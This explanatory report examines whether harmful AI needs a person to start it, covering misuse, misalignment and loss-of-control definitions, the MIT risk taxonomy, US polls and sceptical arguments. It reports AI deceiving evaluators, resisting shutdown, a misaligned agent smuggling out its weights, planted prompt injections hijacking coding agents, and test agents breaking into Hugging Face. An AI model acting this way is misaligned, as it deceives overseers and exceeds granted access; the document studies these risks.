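# Public fears that AI could turn against humans, and whether a person would have to start it

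## What it means for a person to start the harm

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns from data how to produce text, images, predictions and decisions. Some AI systems now also browse the web, run programs and operate other computers. Many people fear that AI will one day do great harm, but they disagree about whether it could turn on humans by itself or whether a person would have to make it do so.

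Much of the difficulty is that "making" an AI do harm, or starting the harm, can mean three things. A person can build the system that does the harm and switch it on, instruct the system to cause the harm, or intend the harm, which means wanting it to happen and acting so that it will.

In this report, harm counts as human-started if a person either ordered it or intended it. The two usually go together, but either can occur without the other. Someone who strips the safeguards from a powerful system and releases it, hoping it will wreck something, intends harm without ordering any. A clerk who types in a shut-off command dictated by a superior has ordered the shut-off, but may not wish anyone harm.

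Building an AI system does not count as starting the harm it causes. People build and switch on every AI system, so if that were enough, a person would have started the harm even when a machine attacked its makers despite all their efforts to prevent it. The answer to whether a person has to start the harm would then always be yes, without settling whether anybody has to want the harm. Builders may well deserve blame for what their product does, even if they neither ordered nor intended it.

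### Where a model's behaviour comes from

A better argument for tracing everything back to the builders starts with how conventional programs work. Programmers write the instructions line by line, so when a program does damage, somebody wrote the line that caused it, on purpose or by accident. If AI worked that way, an AI that set out to attack people would almost certainly be one that somebody had programmed to do so.

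Today's AI systems are built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, describes how developers produce one. The model consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In the first stage, pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or sound through the model. When its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the next output a little better. Language models mostly learn to predict the next piece of text at this stage. In the second stage, post-training, developers reward outputs that people prefer or that a checker can confirm as correct, and penalise the rest, with the algorithm again adjusting the weights.

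Developers choose the training examples and the scoring, which strongly influence how a model behaves. But nobody writes the behaviour itself, so developers have to test the finished model to find out what it does.

The same experts describe an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place in a game. When the researchers moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old location. Nobody had instructed the AI to go there. The training had rewarded going to the coin and going to that spot equally, so no one could tell from the scores which of the two the AI had learned. In another experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were right, but the answers were not right any more often.

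A model on its own only returns outputs. Developers turn it into a usable system by adding other software. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The added software lets the model make a plan, use a tool such as a web browser, check the result and choose the next step. An agent's autonomy is how far it can go without step-by-step human direction, and it comes in degrees.

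If a chatbot gives terrible advice, somebody still has to follow it, whereas an AI agent can carry out a bad idea itself. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that such systems can do damage "without an identifiable human in the loop".

### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Researchers have their own words for the ways in which things might go wrong, and they do not all use them alike.

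Misuse is a person deliberately using AI to harm others. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), written at Google DeepMind, defines it more narrowly, as a user instructing the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match skilled people at most mental tasks.) That definition suits a company guarding its product against hackers, but it leaves out a company or government that builds a system to do harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts states and corporations among the possible misusers. The wider meaning is better here, because whether a person would have to start the harm doesn't depend on whether that person is a customer or the manufacturer.

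Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its makers or users did not want it to have. Having an aim here means only that the system's behaviour steers consistently towards some result, as the game-playing AI steered towards the coin's old location. It does not imply sentience, the capacity to feel. Shah and colleagues again use a narrower definition, in which a misaligned system causes the harm knowingly, though they count acting on a learned, instinctive bias as knowing. If the system did not know that harm would follow, they call it a mistake.

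Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. There is no agreement on how severe the situation must be for the term to apply. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) finds no common definition among those it reviews and proposes three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. Only the last two count as loss of control proper, and the strict kind is permanent and affects every country. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* applies the term only when regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It also distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine the people overseeing them, from passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that their control lapses.

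Harm can begin with either misuse or misalignment, and both can lead to a loss of control, so losing control of an AI system doesn't always mean that the system started the harm by itself. The same experts list reasons why someone might deliberately direct an AI system to escape human control, including malice, a belief that people should have less control over AI, and an emotional attachment to a system they want freed from restrictions. The experts describe misalignment as the more common worry. Still, a person who let a system loose on purpose would have started whatever harm they meant it to do, even if nobody controlled the system afterward.

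### One blackout, four histories

Suppose the power fails across a city one winter night, and the last commands before the failure came from an AI agent that helps run the grid. Several different chains of events could have led to this same outcome.

In one history, a criminal gang wants a ransom, gets access to the agent and orders it to shut down the lines. This is misuse, and a person started it on any reading. That remains true if the gang never touches the controls. The United Nations panel describes attacks on popular AI coding agents in which outsiders planted instructions in documentation or code that the agent would read. As many as 84% of the attempts got the agent to run a harmful command. A grid agent might follow instructions planted in a maintenance manual in the same way. The orders would then have come from whoever altered the manual, not from the power company's staff or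 the agent's makers.

The blackout could also happen without the gang, if the operators told the agent to keep costs down and it blacked out the city while doing so. In the simplest version, from Shah and colleagues, the agent doesn't know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads it and burns it out. They class this as a mistake, and a tired engineer could have made the same one. In a more troubling version, the agent is misaligned. It correctly predicts that the line will fail but overloads it anyway, because its training rewarded low costs and didn't penalize blackouts. In both versions, nobody ordered or intended an outage, so the harm is not human-started. The ordinary question fits this case poorly because the agent did not turn on anyone either, since harming the city's residents was never part of its goal.

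In a third version of the blackout, the agent cuts the power because it wants to hurt the people who rely on electricity. Whether a machine could want this is a large, separate question. If it could, we would need to know where the wish came from to decide whether a person started the harm. If a trainer put the wish there, the harm is human-started because the trainer intended it, even if the trainer died years before the blackout. If the wish grew out of training meant to produce a helpful assistant, no person ordered or intended the attack. Of all the blackouts described here, only this last one fully matches the fear of AI turning on us by itself.

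In the last history, a power company spends ten years handing its agents the demand forecasts, then the repair schedule, then the switching. Each step saves money and seems to work. The staff who knew how to run the grid by hand retire. One night the company's agents and those of its neighbours react to one another's moves, the load swings back and forth, and the lines trip. The people in the control room see it happening but cannot follow it fast enough to step in. This is passive loss of control. Shah and colleagues would call it a structural risk, one that no change to a single person's behaviour or a single system would have prevented, and Grey and Segerie call such harms "systemic". An inquiry would find that people approved many of the decisions that led to the blackout, but none of those decisions was to black out the city, so this harm is not human-started either.

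In all four histories, people had connected an agent to the grid and given it permission to throw the switches. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts a lot of weight on choices like these: how critical the setting is (energy grids are one of its examples), what the system can access and what it has permission to do. Taking away the permission might have prevented all four blackouts. But people gave that permission in every case, so an investigator cannot use it to work out which history happened.

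Grey and Segerie expect most real-world AI risks to combine several causes, and Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out a copy of its weights. A gang might also order an AI agent to black out one district, only for the agent to black out the whole region. The gang started the outage in the district, but whether it also started the wider one depends on whether it meant, or would even have wanted, to cause an outage that large.

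### How the MIT repository sorts causes

A team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other institutions has tried to sort the whole literature on AI risk along similar lines. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, collected 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI, extracted 1,725 entries from them, and built a scheme that they call the Causal Taxonomy. It has three parts:

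- **Entity:** whether a decision or action by a human causes the risk, or one by an AI system.
- **Intent:** whether the harm is an expected or an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Timing:** whether the risk arises before or after deployment, the point at which a trained system goes into use.

Each part also has an "other" category. For entity, it covers risks that arise from people and AI interacting and risks whose source is unclear.

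The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced the fourth and latest version of the database. Of the entries with enough information to classify, the team attributed 42% to AI systems, 38% to humans and 21% to "other" (figures are rounded). Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. Risks after deployment made up 62%, and risks before deployment made up 13%.

The human share includes unintended harm, such as harm from a developer's careless choice of training data, so it is not a measure of human-started harm. *MIT living AI Risk Repository*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, groups entries by who caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and when it occurred relative to deployment, although its totals differ slightly from those in the 2026 paper. Intentional harm by humans after deployment accounts for 18% of entries, unintentional harm by AI systems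 after deployment for 15%, and intentional harm by AI systems after deployment for 5%. Across all timings, intentional harm by humans accounts for about 23%, which is the closest measure of human-started harm in the data.

Even that match is loose, because "intentional" in this scheme requires only that the outcome was expected. A firm that foresees job losses from its product and sells it anyway could be grouped with the gang that sent the ransom note. Similarly, the AI agent that predicted the line's failure and carried on would be grouped with the agent that wanted people to suffer. The division between human and AI causes is also blurred, and Slattery and colleagues call it a simplification. The entry for AI pursuing its own goals, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* page, says that humans may introduce the misaligned behaviour during design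 and development.

These percentages are shares of entries in documents, not probabilities. An entry about plagiarism counts as much as one about a pandemic, and a document that splits a single danger under ten headings can contribute ten entries. Slattery and colleagues state that they could not capture how likely or how severe any of the risks is. For the first version of the repository, which had 777 risks from 43 documents, MIT Sloan, the university's business school, reported 51% for AI and 34% for humans. The AI share has since dropped by nine points while the team added documents, which could have happened without any change in the danger from AI.

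## Whom people expect to do the harm: what surveys find

Specialists wrote the documents in the MIT repository, so its percentages are weak evidence of what the public expects. Opinion polls are better evidence, though the answers depend heavily on how pollsters ask the question. The polls below come from the United States, and people in Germany or China may answer differently.

### People using AI, or AI acting alone

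The most direct evidence comes from *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, a national poll of adults that the Quinnipiac University Poll released on 30 September 2026. Pollsters asked people which worried them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming humanity. More people chose humans (52%) than autonomous agents (33%). Another 12% gave no opinion, and 2% volunteered that they expected no harm to humanity.

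Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, took this to mean that Americans are "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. That reads a little too much into the result, because the pollsters recorded which worry was bigger for each person, not how much bigger. Someone whose two worries were almost equal counted the same as someone who found the idea of a rogue machine silly.

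In the same poll, 73% of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Only 33% chose autonomous agents as the greater worry, so at least 40% of adults were concerned about survival but did not choose agents. Some of them may have had no opinion on which was the greater worry, but 52% of adults chose humans. Because 73% and 52% add up to 125%, at least a quarter of all adults must have both chosen humans and been concerned about survival.

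These shares are minimums, and the real ones could be much higher. The minimums also depend on counting people who were only "somewhat" concerned. The very concerned made up 38%, and in principle up to 33 of those 38 percentage points could be people who chose autonomous agents.

It is hard to know what the people in that 40% had in mind. Some may picture future AI as a weapon, used for example by a terrorist group to design a virus, in which case their worry about survival is about people. Others may think a machine could attack by itself but expect criminals and governments to do harm with AI first. The question about survival didn't specify who or what would pose the threat, so the 73% is not the share of people who expect AI to rebel.

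Harm that nobody intends is also hard to assign to either humans or agents. The grid agent that caused a blackout by cutting costs would presumably count as an autonomous agent, but the power company that gradually handed over its controls fits neither answer well. Some of the 33% may therefore expect bad accidents rather than an attack.

### What happens when people can hold both worries

Less than two weeks before the Quinnipiac release, a poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. An even larger majority had a different worry about the models. Since each worry drew a majority, some respondents must have reported both.

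The two polls measured different things, so a majority in one and a third in the other need not contradict each other. Quinnipiac used a forced-choice question, so a person who feared both criminals and rogue machines could pick only one of them.

Suppose 100 people rate from 0 to 10 how much they worry about humans using AI to do harm and about AI acting alone. Sixty give 8 to humans using AI and 7 to AI acting alone, and the other forty do the reverse. The averages are 7.6 and 7.4, which a pollster would report as a tie, with everybody seriously worried about both. Asked which worry is greater, 60% of the same people would choose humans using AI and 40% would choose AI acting alone. Now suppose the sixty instead give AI acting alone a 0 because they think it couldn't happen. The choice would still split 60% to 40%, even though most of the group would not be worried about AI acting alone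 at all.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) had people rate risks separately, and the results were close to a tie. The firm interviewed 2,000 American adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published the results. Respondents judged whether each risk on a list was a good reason not to develop "Expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts. Systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways were a good reason for 64% of respondents, military surveillance and automated weapons for 61%, and a massive concentration of wealth and power for 63%.

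The firm then asked about "Superhuman AI", which would far outperform the best people at nearly all mental tasks. In response, 66% said AI systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to develop it, and 65% said the same of power becoming concentrated in the hands of whoever creates it. The margin of error was 2.2 points, so these gaps between human-driven and machine-driven dangers are too small to mean much.

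Separate ratings also have a weakness, because people can agree with every item without choosing between them. All six risks of expert-level AI scored between 59% and 64%, even though they ranged from mass unemployment to AI systems coordinating without humans. It seems unlikely that people find such different dangers almost equally troubling. Many probably have a general feeling about AI and apply it to each risk on the list.

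The firm had also told people to imagine systems that "can independently pursue complex goals". It then asked whether the danger would be a good reason not to build them, not whether they were likely. Someone who thinks such systems are unrealistic could still answer yes, so the ratings don't show that two thirds of Americans expect AI to escape control.

Still, separate ratings better show how many people take seriously the idea of AI acting alone, because respondents don't have to choose between worries. The CBS News majority suggests the share is well above Quinnipiac's 33%.

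### Whether a person has to be involved

People can worry more about misuse and still believe that AI could do harm without a person starting it. The 52% who chose humans in the Quinnipiac poll may include many who think a machine could attack on its own but consider that less likely, or further off.

None of these surveys includes a direct question about whether harmful AI needs a person behind it. A pollster could ask, for example, "Could an AI system ever set out to harm people if no person had told it to or wanted it to?" A follow-up question would have to separate people who think this is impossible from those who think it is possible but unlikely, because only the first group believes a person is required.

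The closest evidence comes from a University of Wisconsin-Madison survey of 2,519 adults, conducted online in October 2025 and reported in *U.S. public attitudes on artificial intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026). It covered generative AI, which produces new text, images or music, as ChatGPT does. Of those surveyed, 41.5% agreed at least somewhat that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", 33.3% disagreed, and 25.2% neither agreed nor disagreed.

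The most common view was that these systems only follow instructions, but a majority did not hold it. Few respondents felt strongly either way, with 7.4% strongly agreeing and 7.8% strongly disagreeing. About 60% chose one of the three middle options.

The statement is also an imperfect measure of who people think would start the harm. It concerns the chatbots and image generators that people used in 2025, so someone could agree with it and still fear later systems. An AI system can also follow an instruction and do harm that nobody wanted, as the cost-cutting grid agent did. Some of those who disagreed may have meant only that chatbots get things wrong or refuse requests, not that they could turn on people.

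The introductions to the survey may have influenced the answers, too. All respondents read that some AI technologies "can do what they need to do without human supervision", which makes AI sound independent. Before the questions on generative AI, they read that it is "a tool", which makes it sound like something that acts only when a person uses it. It isn't clear which description had more effect.

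In the same survey, 15% of respondents agreed that AI only makes things up "when someone uses it in a bad way", 49% disagreed, and the rest were in between. This suggests that about half of respondents think AI can go wrong without a bad user, though making things up is much less serious than attacking people.

A larger majority, 69.5%, agreed that using AI in science and technology will have harmful unintended consequences. This is probably the clearest sign in any of the polls that Americans expect harm nobody meant to cause. But the result doesn't show how severe they expect that harm to be, since unintended consequences could range from students losing the habit of writing to a catastrophe. In addition, 51.7% expected valuable unintended outcomes.

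Only 22.3% of the Wisconsin respondents agreed that generative AI can make the right decisions without human supervision, and 20.2% agreed that it can tell right from wrong. Doubting that AI can tell right from wrong is compatible with either view of who starts the harm. A system that can't tell the difference might be a tool that does nothing until somebody uses it, or it might be the kind that would hurt people by itself.

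In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, about 8 in 10 adults considered it extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). This is further indirect evidence, since a person who was sure that AI could never escape human control would have little reason to want this. But "human control" could also mean that a doctor, and not a program, makes the final decision about a patient, so the result doesn't show how many people think machines could rebel.

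### What people know about deception and shutdown

Whether an AI system could start something harmful by itself depends partly on what it can do, and public knowledge of this is patchy. In a poll of 2,351 adults in March 2025, CBS News (2025) found that 67% believed they had a good understanding of what AI is. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge by asking when AI would have various abilities, with answers running from "already can" to "never".

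Many Americans correctly answered that AI can already recommend films and products, and that it cannot feel genuine emotions. Just under half correctly answered that AI can deceive humans, and fewer still that it can take actions to prevent people from shutting it down. More than half were unsure or wrong about each of these two abilities, which the firm says AI already has and which are important to the fear of AI turning on people.

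The firm divided survey respondents into high, moderate and low scorers on its knowledge questions. The high scorers were more concerned about nearly every risk, whether machines or their users caused it. Among high scorers, 77% saw systems becoming impossible to control as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 52% of low scorers. The gap was similar for the concentration of power in its creators, at 75% and 48%.

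The results suggest that fear of machines and fear of the people behind them tend to rise together. They don't show that learning about AI makes people more afraid of it. The knowledge score included the questions about deception and shutdown, so people already inclined to believe alarming things about AI would have scored higher for that reason alone. High scorers were also older than average and more likely to have a college degree.

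People also often don't know how developers' choices lead to bad behaviour in AI. In *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) gave 960 Americans short stories about a fictional chatbot called Waso. In one, a host asks Waso for recipes without nuts because a guest has an allergy. The researchers wrote 24 stories to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, including made-up facts, poor training data and malicious use.

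The participants were widely aware of failures in a chatbot's output, such as false statements, but often unaware of problems that arise earlier, when developers collect data or decide to release a product. This may affect who or what they expect to start the harm, because misalignment comes about during training, where users can't see it. A person who has never thought about training can easily explain a harmful answer by assuming that somebody asked for it, and may find it harder to imagine an AI system acquiring a harmful aim that nobody chose.

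### Fears in people's own words

All the results so far come from pollsters asking people about specific worries. When people name their own worries, they mention both rogue machines and criminals less often.

Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organisation, asked people who see high risks from AI to explain why. Only 11% mentioned people using AI for nefarious purposes, including crime. One man in his forties said criminals could fake a person's voice and likeness to steal an identity or frame somebody innocent. The most common reason, according to Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI*, was the erosion of human skills and connections, which could result from relying on AI too much, without anyone being hostile.

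Civiqs (2025), another polling firm, found that two thirds of Americans did not trust AI to be safe. The main reason they gave, in their own words, was that it produces inaccurate output. This problem, too, can arise without anyone intending harm, and anyone who has used a chatbot has probably encountered it.

The percentages are much higher when pollsters give people a list of worries. In August 2025, Reuters and the polling company Ipsos asked 4,446 adults about one such list. According to Government Technology's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?*, 77% were worried about AI's part in "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals", which is a fear of misuse by foreign governments. Fewer were worried about permanent job losses (71%), the replacement of relationships (66%) and electricity use (61%).

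Misuse gets 11% in one survey and 77% in another. The comparison is rough, because Pew's figure covers only people who consider the risks high and the Reuters/Ipsos item is about one specific kind of misuse. But much of the gap must come from how the questions were asked. An open question picks up what is already on people's minds, and most people give only one or two reasons. A list reminds them of dangers they agree are serious but would not have thought of at that moment.

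The choice of items also matters, since respondents can tick only the worries on the list. Clearer Thinking, which runs psychology studies, compiled its list by searching the internet for concerns about AI and adding worries its staff had heard from others. One item was the spread of low-quality AI content. This method seems sensible, though it favours the worries of people who post online.

Long interviews with Americans about AI, conducted by the polling company YouGov and sorted by topic, give a slightly different impression. More interviewees brought up misuse and the prevention of harm than the social effects of AI, although social effects got more mentions overall. Misuse and harm prevention was also the most emotionally charged topic. YouGov's analysts read this as a fairly widespread belief that bad actors could turn AI against the public. That is plausible, but the topic also included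 AI encouraging vulnerable users to harm themselves, which may not involve a bad actor.

Fear of misuse seems to be widespread and strongly felt, but it is not usually the first thing that comes to mind. Open-ended questions are the better way to learn what Americans fear most in daily life. Lists of possible harms are more useful for learning whether they can imagine a person using AI as a weapon, or an AI acting without a person directing it, because most people will not mention such things until asked.

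### How many people expect extinction

The same problem is worse for human extinction, the most extreme outcome. The reported share of the public that believes in it ranges from about a sixth to two thirds.

The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. In September the news outlet Politico asked over 2,000 adults how great the chance was that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that about two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance. The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, in *ABD'lilerin çoğunluğu yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, reports that a third of respondents to the same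 poll chose "moderate", 20% a seriously high risk, and 17% "almost certain".

| Source | Answers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Landymore, on Politico's poll, September 2026 | At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds |
| Anadolu Ajansı, on the same poll | A seriously high risk or almost certain | 37% |
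| Jain, on The Argument's poll, May to June 2026 | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Landymore, on Politico's poll | Almost certain | 17% |

The three polls differ in more than wording. The Argument questioned registered voters, while the other two questioned adults in general, and the summer passed between the first poll and the others. But even within the Politico poll, where the same people answered the same question, the figure ranges from 17% to about two thirds depending on which answers one adds up. Much depends on how one counts the third of respondents who chose "moderate". Landymore's headline counts them among the terrified, which is an exaggeration, because someone who has never thought about the matter may well pick the middle of the scale as the safest answer.

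Answers also depend on whether a survey asks what AI could do or what it will do. A person can consistently believe that AI could destroy humanity but probably won't, and would then be in Politico's two thirds but not in The Argument's 27%. The time frame matters too, since a person may find extinction plausible within 50 years but not within 10. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked about the two periods separately.

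Only 6% of the voters in The Argument's poll listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not list AI, and only about 2% did both. Jain's explanation is that the danger stays theoretical for people until they see effects in their own lives. Some people may also say "likely" without having thought it through, which is another reason to be careful with these numbers. Someone who really expected AI to wipe out humanity would surely rank it above the price of petrol, unless they thought it was a long way off or that politicians could do nothing about it.

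These questions also don't specify how the extinction would begin. Extinction "because of AI" would include a war in which generals relied on AI to pick targets, a plague that a cult designed with a chatbot's help, and a machine that killed everybody for reasons of its own. The extinction figures show how pessimistic people are about AI, but they don't support either side of the argument over whether a person would have to start the harm.

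### How opinion has moved

Americans have become more negative about AI since 2024, but the most recent change is small. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 50% a year earlier. The later poll alone has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so opinion may well not have changed over that year.

Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives in March 2026, up 11 points since the previous April. In September, after a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, Quinnipiac's figure was 53%. The warnings may have had no effect, or people worried about rogue agents may not expect them to interfere with day-to-day life.

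Fear about jobs has grown. Gallup (2026) found that 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next ten years, up from 73% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 62% to 75%. Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Half described themselves as worried, as did 48% of those who use AI every day, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the worry.

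Liberals and conservatives now differ more in their fears about AI, at least about the worst predicted outcomes. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 about AI ending humanity. The liberal share has since risen to 61%, while the conservative share has barely changed, at 44%. Similarly, in Politico's poll, 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity.

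The parties were much closer on risk in general, at least in late 2025. In the Wisconsin survey, 48.7% of Democrats and 47.0% of Republicans placed AI's risk to society in the top two of five categories. The parties may agree that AI is risky but disagree about how severe the risk is, or they may have moved apart in the months between the polls.

These trends concern jobs, daily life, anger and the end of humanity. None of them measures whether people expect human users or autonomous agents to do the harm, so they don't show whether Americans have come to fear the machines more and the people behind them less.

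## The view that harmful AI needs a person behind it

In the Quinnipiac poll, about half of Americans worried more about people using AI than about AI agents acting alone. Some well-known researchers agree, and a few go further, arguing that a machine would never try to dominate people unless someone gave it the desire to.

### The argument from evolution

In 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued on biological grounds that a sentient AI wouldn't want to take over the world. They made the case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American. LeCun had won the 2018 Turing Award.

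They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal. It helps an animal achieve a goal, but the goal has to come from somewhere else. In living things, goals came from natural selection, which favoured animals that survived and reproduced. The resulting instincts are present even in the simplest organisms, so they don't depend on intelligence.

Zador and LeCun argue that people overlook this because our ancestors were often violent primates whose intelligence helped them rise in the group, so we assume that intelligence and ambition belong together. But intelligence, they say, does not create a drive to dominate any more than horns do. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, and orangutans mostly live alone. The males of both species do fight over females, which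 Zador and LeCun take as a sign that dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

Zador and LeCun argue that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it". They conclude that a machine will lack the drive to dominate unless someone puts it there. They can imagine armies of superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, but say even those robots would "remain under our command".

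Most of this is convincing, and it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a computer will start wanting power once it becomes clever enough. The last step is weak, because a goal that didn't come from evolution need not be one that people set. The game-playing AI that went to the coin's old location had picked up a goal in training that came from neither evolution nor anyone's wishes. Training might never produce anything as dangerous as a drive to dominate, but an argument about evolution can't establish that, because training is a different process.

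LeCun's more recent arguments are different. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, he was not worried that AI would wipe out humanity. He gave some of his reasons at an event in Seoul that October, covered in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity. He argued that progress comes gradually and in many separate fields, so an all-powerful AI can't suddenly appear.

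The 2019 argument was that machines would have no motive to take over, and it would hold however capable they became. The argument that they aren't smart enough gets weaker as models improve. Gradual progress is a more lasting reason for calm, if people notice the early signs of trouble and act on them.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are similarly calm, but their argument doesn't rely on any claim about what machines want. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they propose treating AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, such as electricity. They expect it to change the world profoundly, but over decades and with people in charge.

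Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish capability, meaning what a system can do, from power, meaning how far it can change the world around it. The fear is that AI becomes more capable, gains power as a result, and then escapes control. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can stop a capable enough system from gaining power, so they try to make sure it has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather prevent it from gaining that power.

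Engineers already have many ways to do this. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that forecasts electricity demand would have no permission to operate the switches. Circuit breakers halt a system automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. Auditors can test it before release, and monitors can alert a person when it behaves oddly. Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve every action, because the approver soon starts approving them without scrutiny.

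Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same thinking to misuse. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketing request from a phishing request, where the aim is to trick people into giving away passwords. Training the model to refuse bad requests will therefore never be enough. The better defences come later, in email filters, secure browsers and staff who can recognise a scam. A robust email filter works the same way whether a criminal or a misaligned AI system sent the message, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect many of the same defences to work against both.

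Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to find out. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers, in early 2025, gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. The risk of nuclear war is different, because no measurement will show that it was zero all along.

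They are more concerned about people using AI for their own ends, through terrorism, cyberwarfare, attacks on democracy or, most commonly, business practices that worsen inequality. They leave military AI out of their analysis, which is a large omission for anyone comparing human-started harm with other kinds, since weapons are the most obvious thing for a government to make with AI.

Later that year, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, treat the break-in as mainly a security failure that known methods would have prevented, and they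 want companies to be liable for what their agents do. But they concede that control is "not a solved problem", that they were "too confident" that companies would take basic precautions, and that they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking.

These concessions are substantial, because even if the original view is right about which precautions work, it could be wrong about how safe people are if companies don't take those precautions.

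### Likelier, or the only way?

People often confuse the claim that misuse is the likelier danger with the claim that an AI system can't do serious harm unless a person orders or intends it. Someone who believes the second claim will naturally believe the first, but the first doesn't support the second.

Suppose misuse has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe this century, and AI acting without a human order has a 2% chance. Misuse is then ten times as likely, but 2% is still too high to ignore. Most people would refuse to board a plane that had a 2% chance of crashing. If AI could not cause a catastrophe without a human order, the 2% would be zero, and any money spent on preventing that kind of catastrophe would be wasted.

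The argument from experience supports only the first claim. Criminals already use AI to fake voices and write scam emails, and governments use it too. In late 2025 the AI company Anthropic reported a cyberattack that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. According to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*, the company said that AI had carried out the attack with almost no human oversight. People still started the attack, however little they did afterwards.

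LeCun could have welcomed this as evidence that people are the problem, but he instead accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to scare politicians into rules that would hurt their competitors.

Experience is a good guide to how people will misuse a new tool, but a poorer guide to what later AI systems might do by themselves. Misuse needs only a willing person and a moderately useful system, whereas an AI acting alone would need to be much more capable. Misuse would therefore probably appear first even if AI acting alone were a real danger. The number of incidents is also weak evidence of how bad the worst one might be.

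Most of the recent writers on this side make only the first claim, though their headlines can suggest otherwise. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, responds to a wave of warnings, including an Anthropic researcher's estimate that there is a more than 10% chance of AI causing human extinction within a decade. Franzen worries less about AI killing everyone than about "some humans using AI to oppress, hurt and kill their fellow humans". Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, describes AI's problems as widespread and multiplying, but sees no "digital demon that kills us all" among them. Grossman's judgement is about the problems AI development is causing and leaves open what a later system could do.

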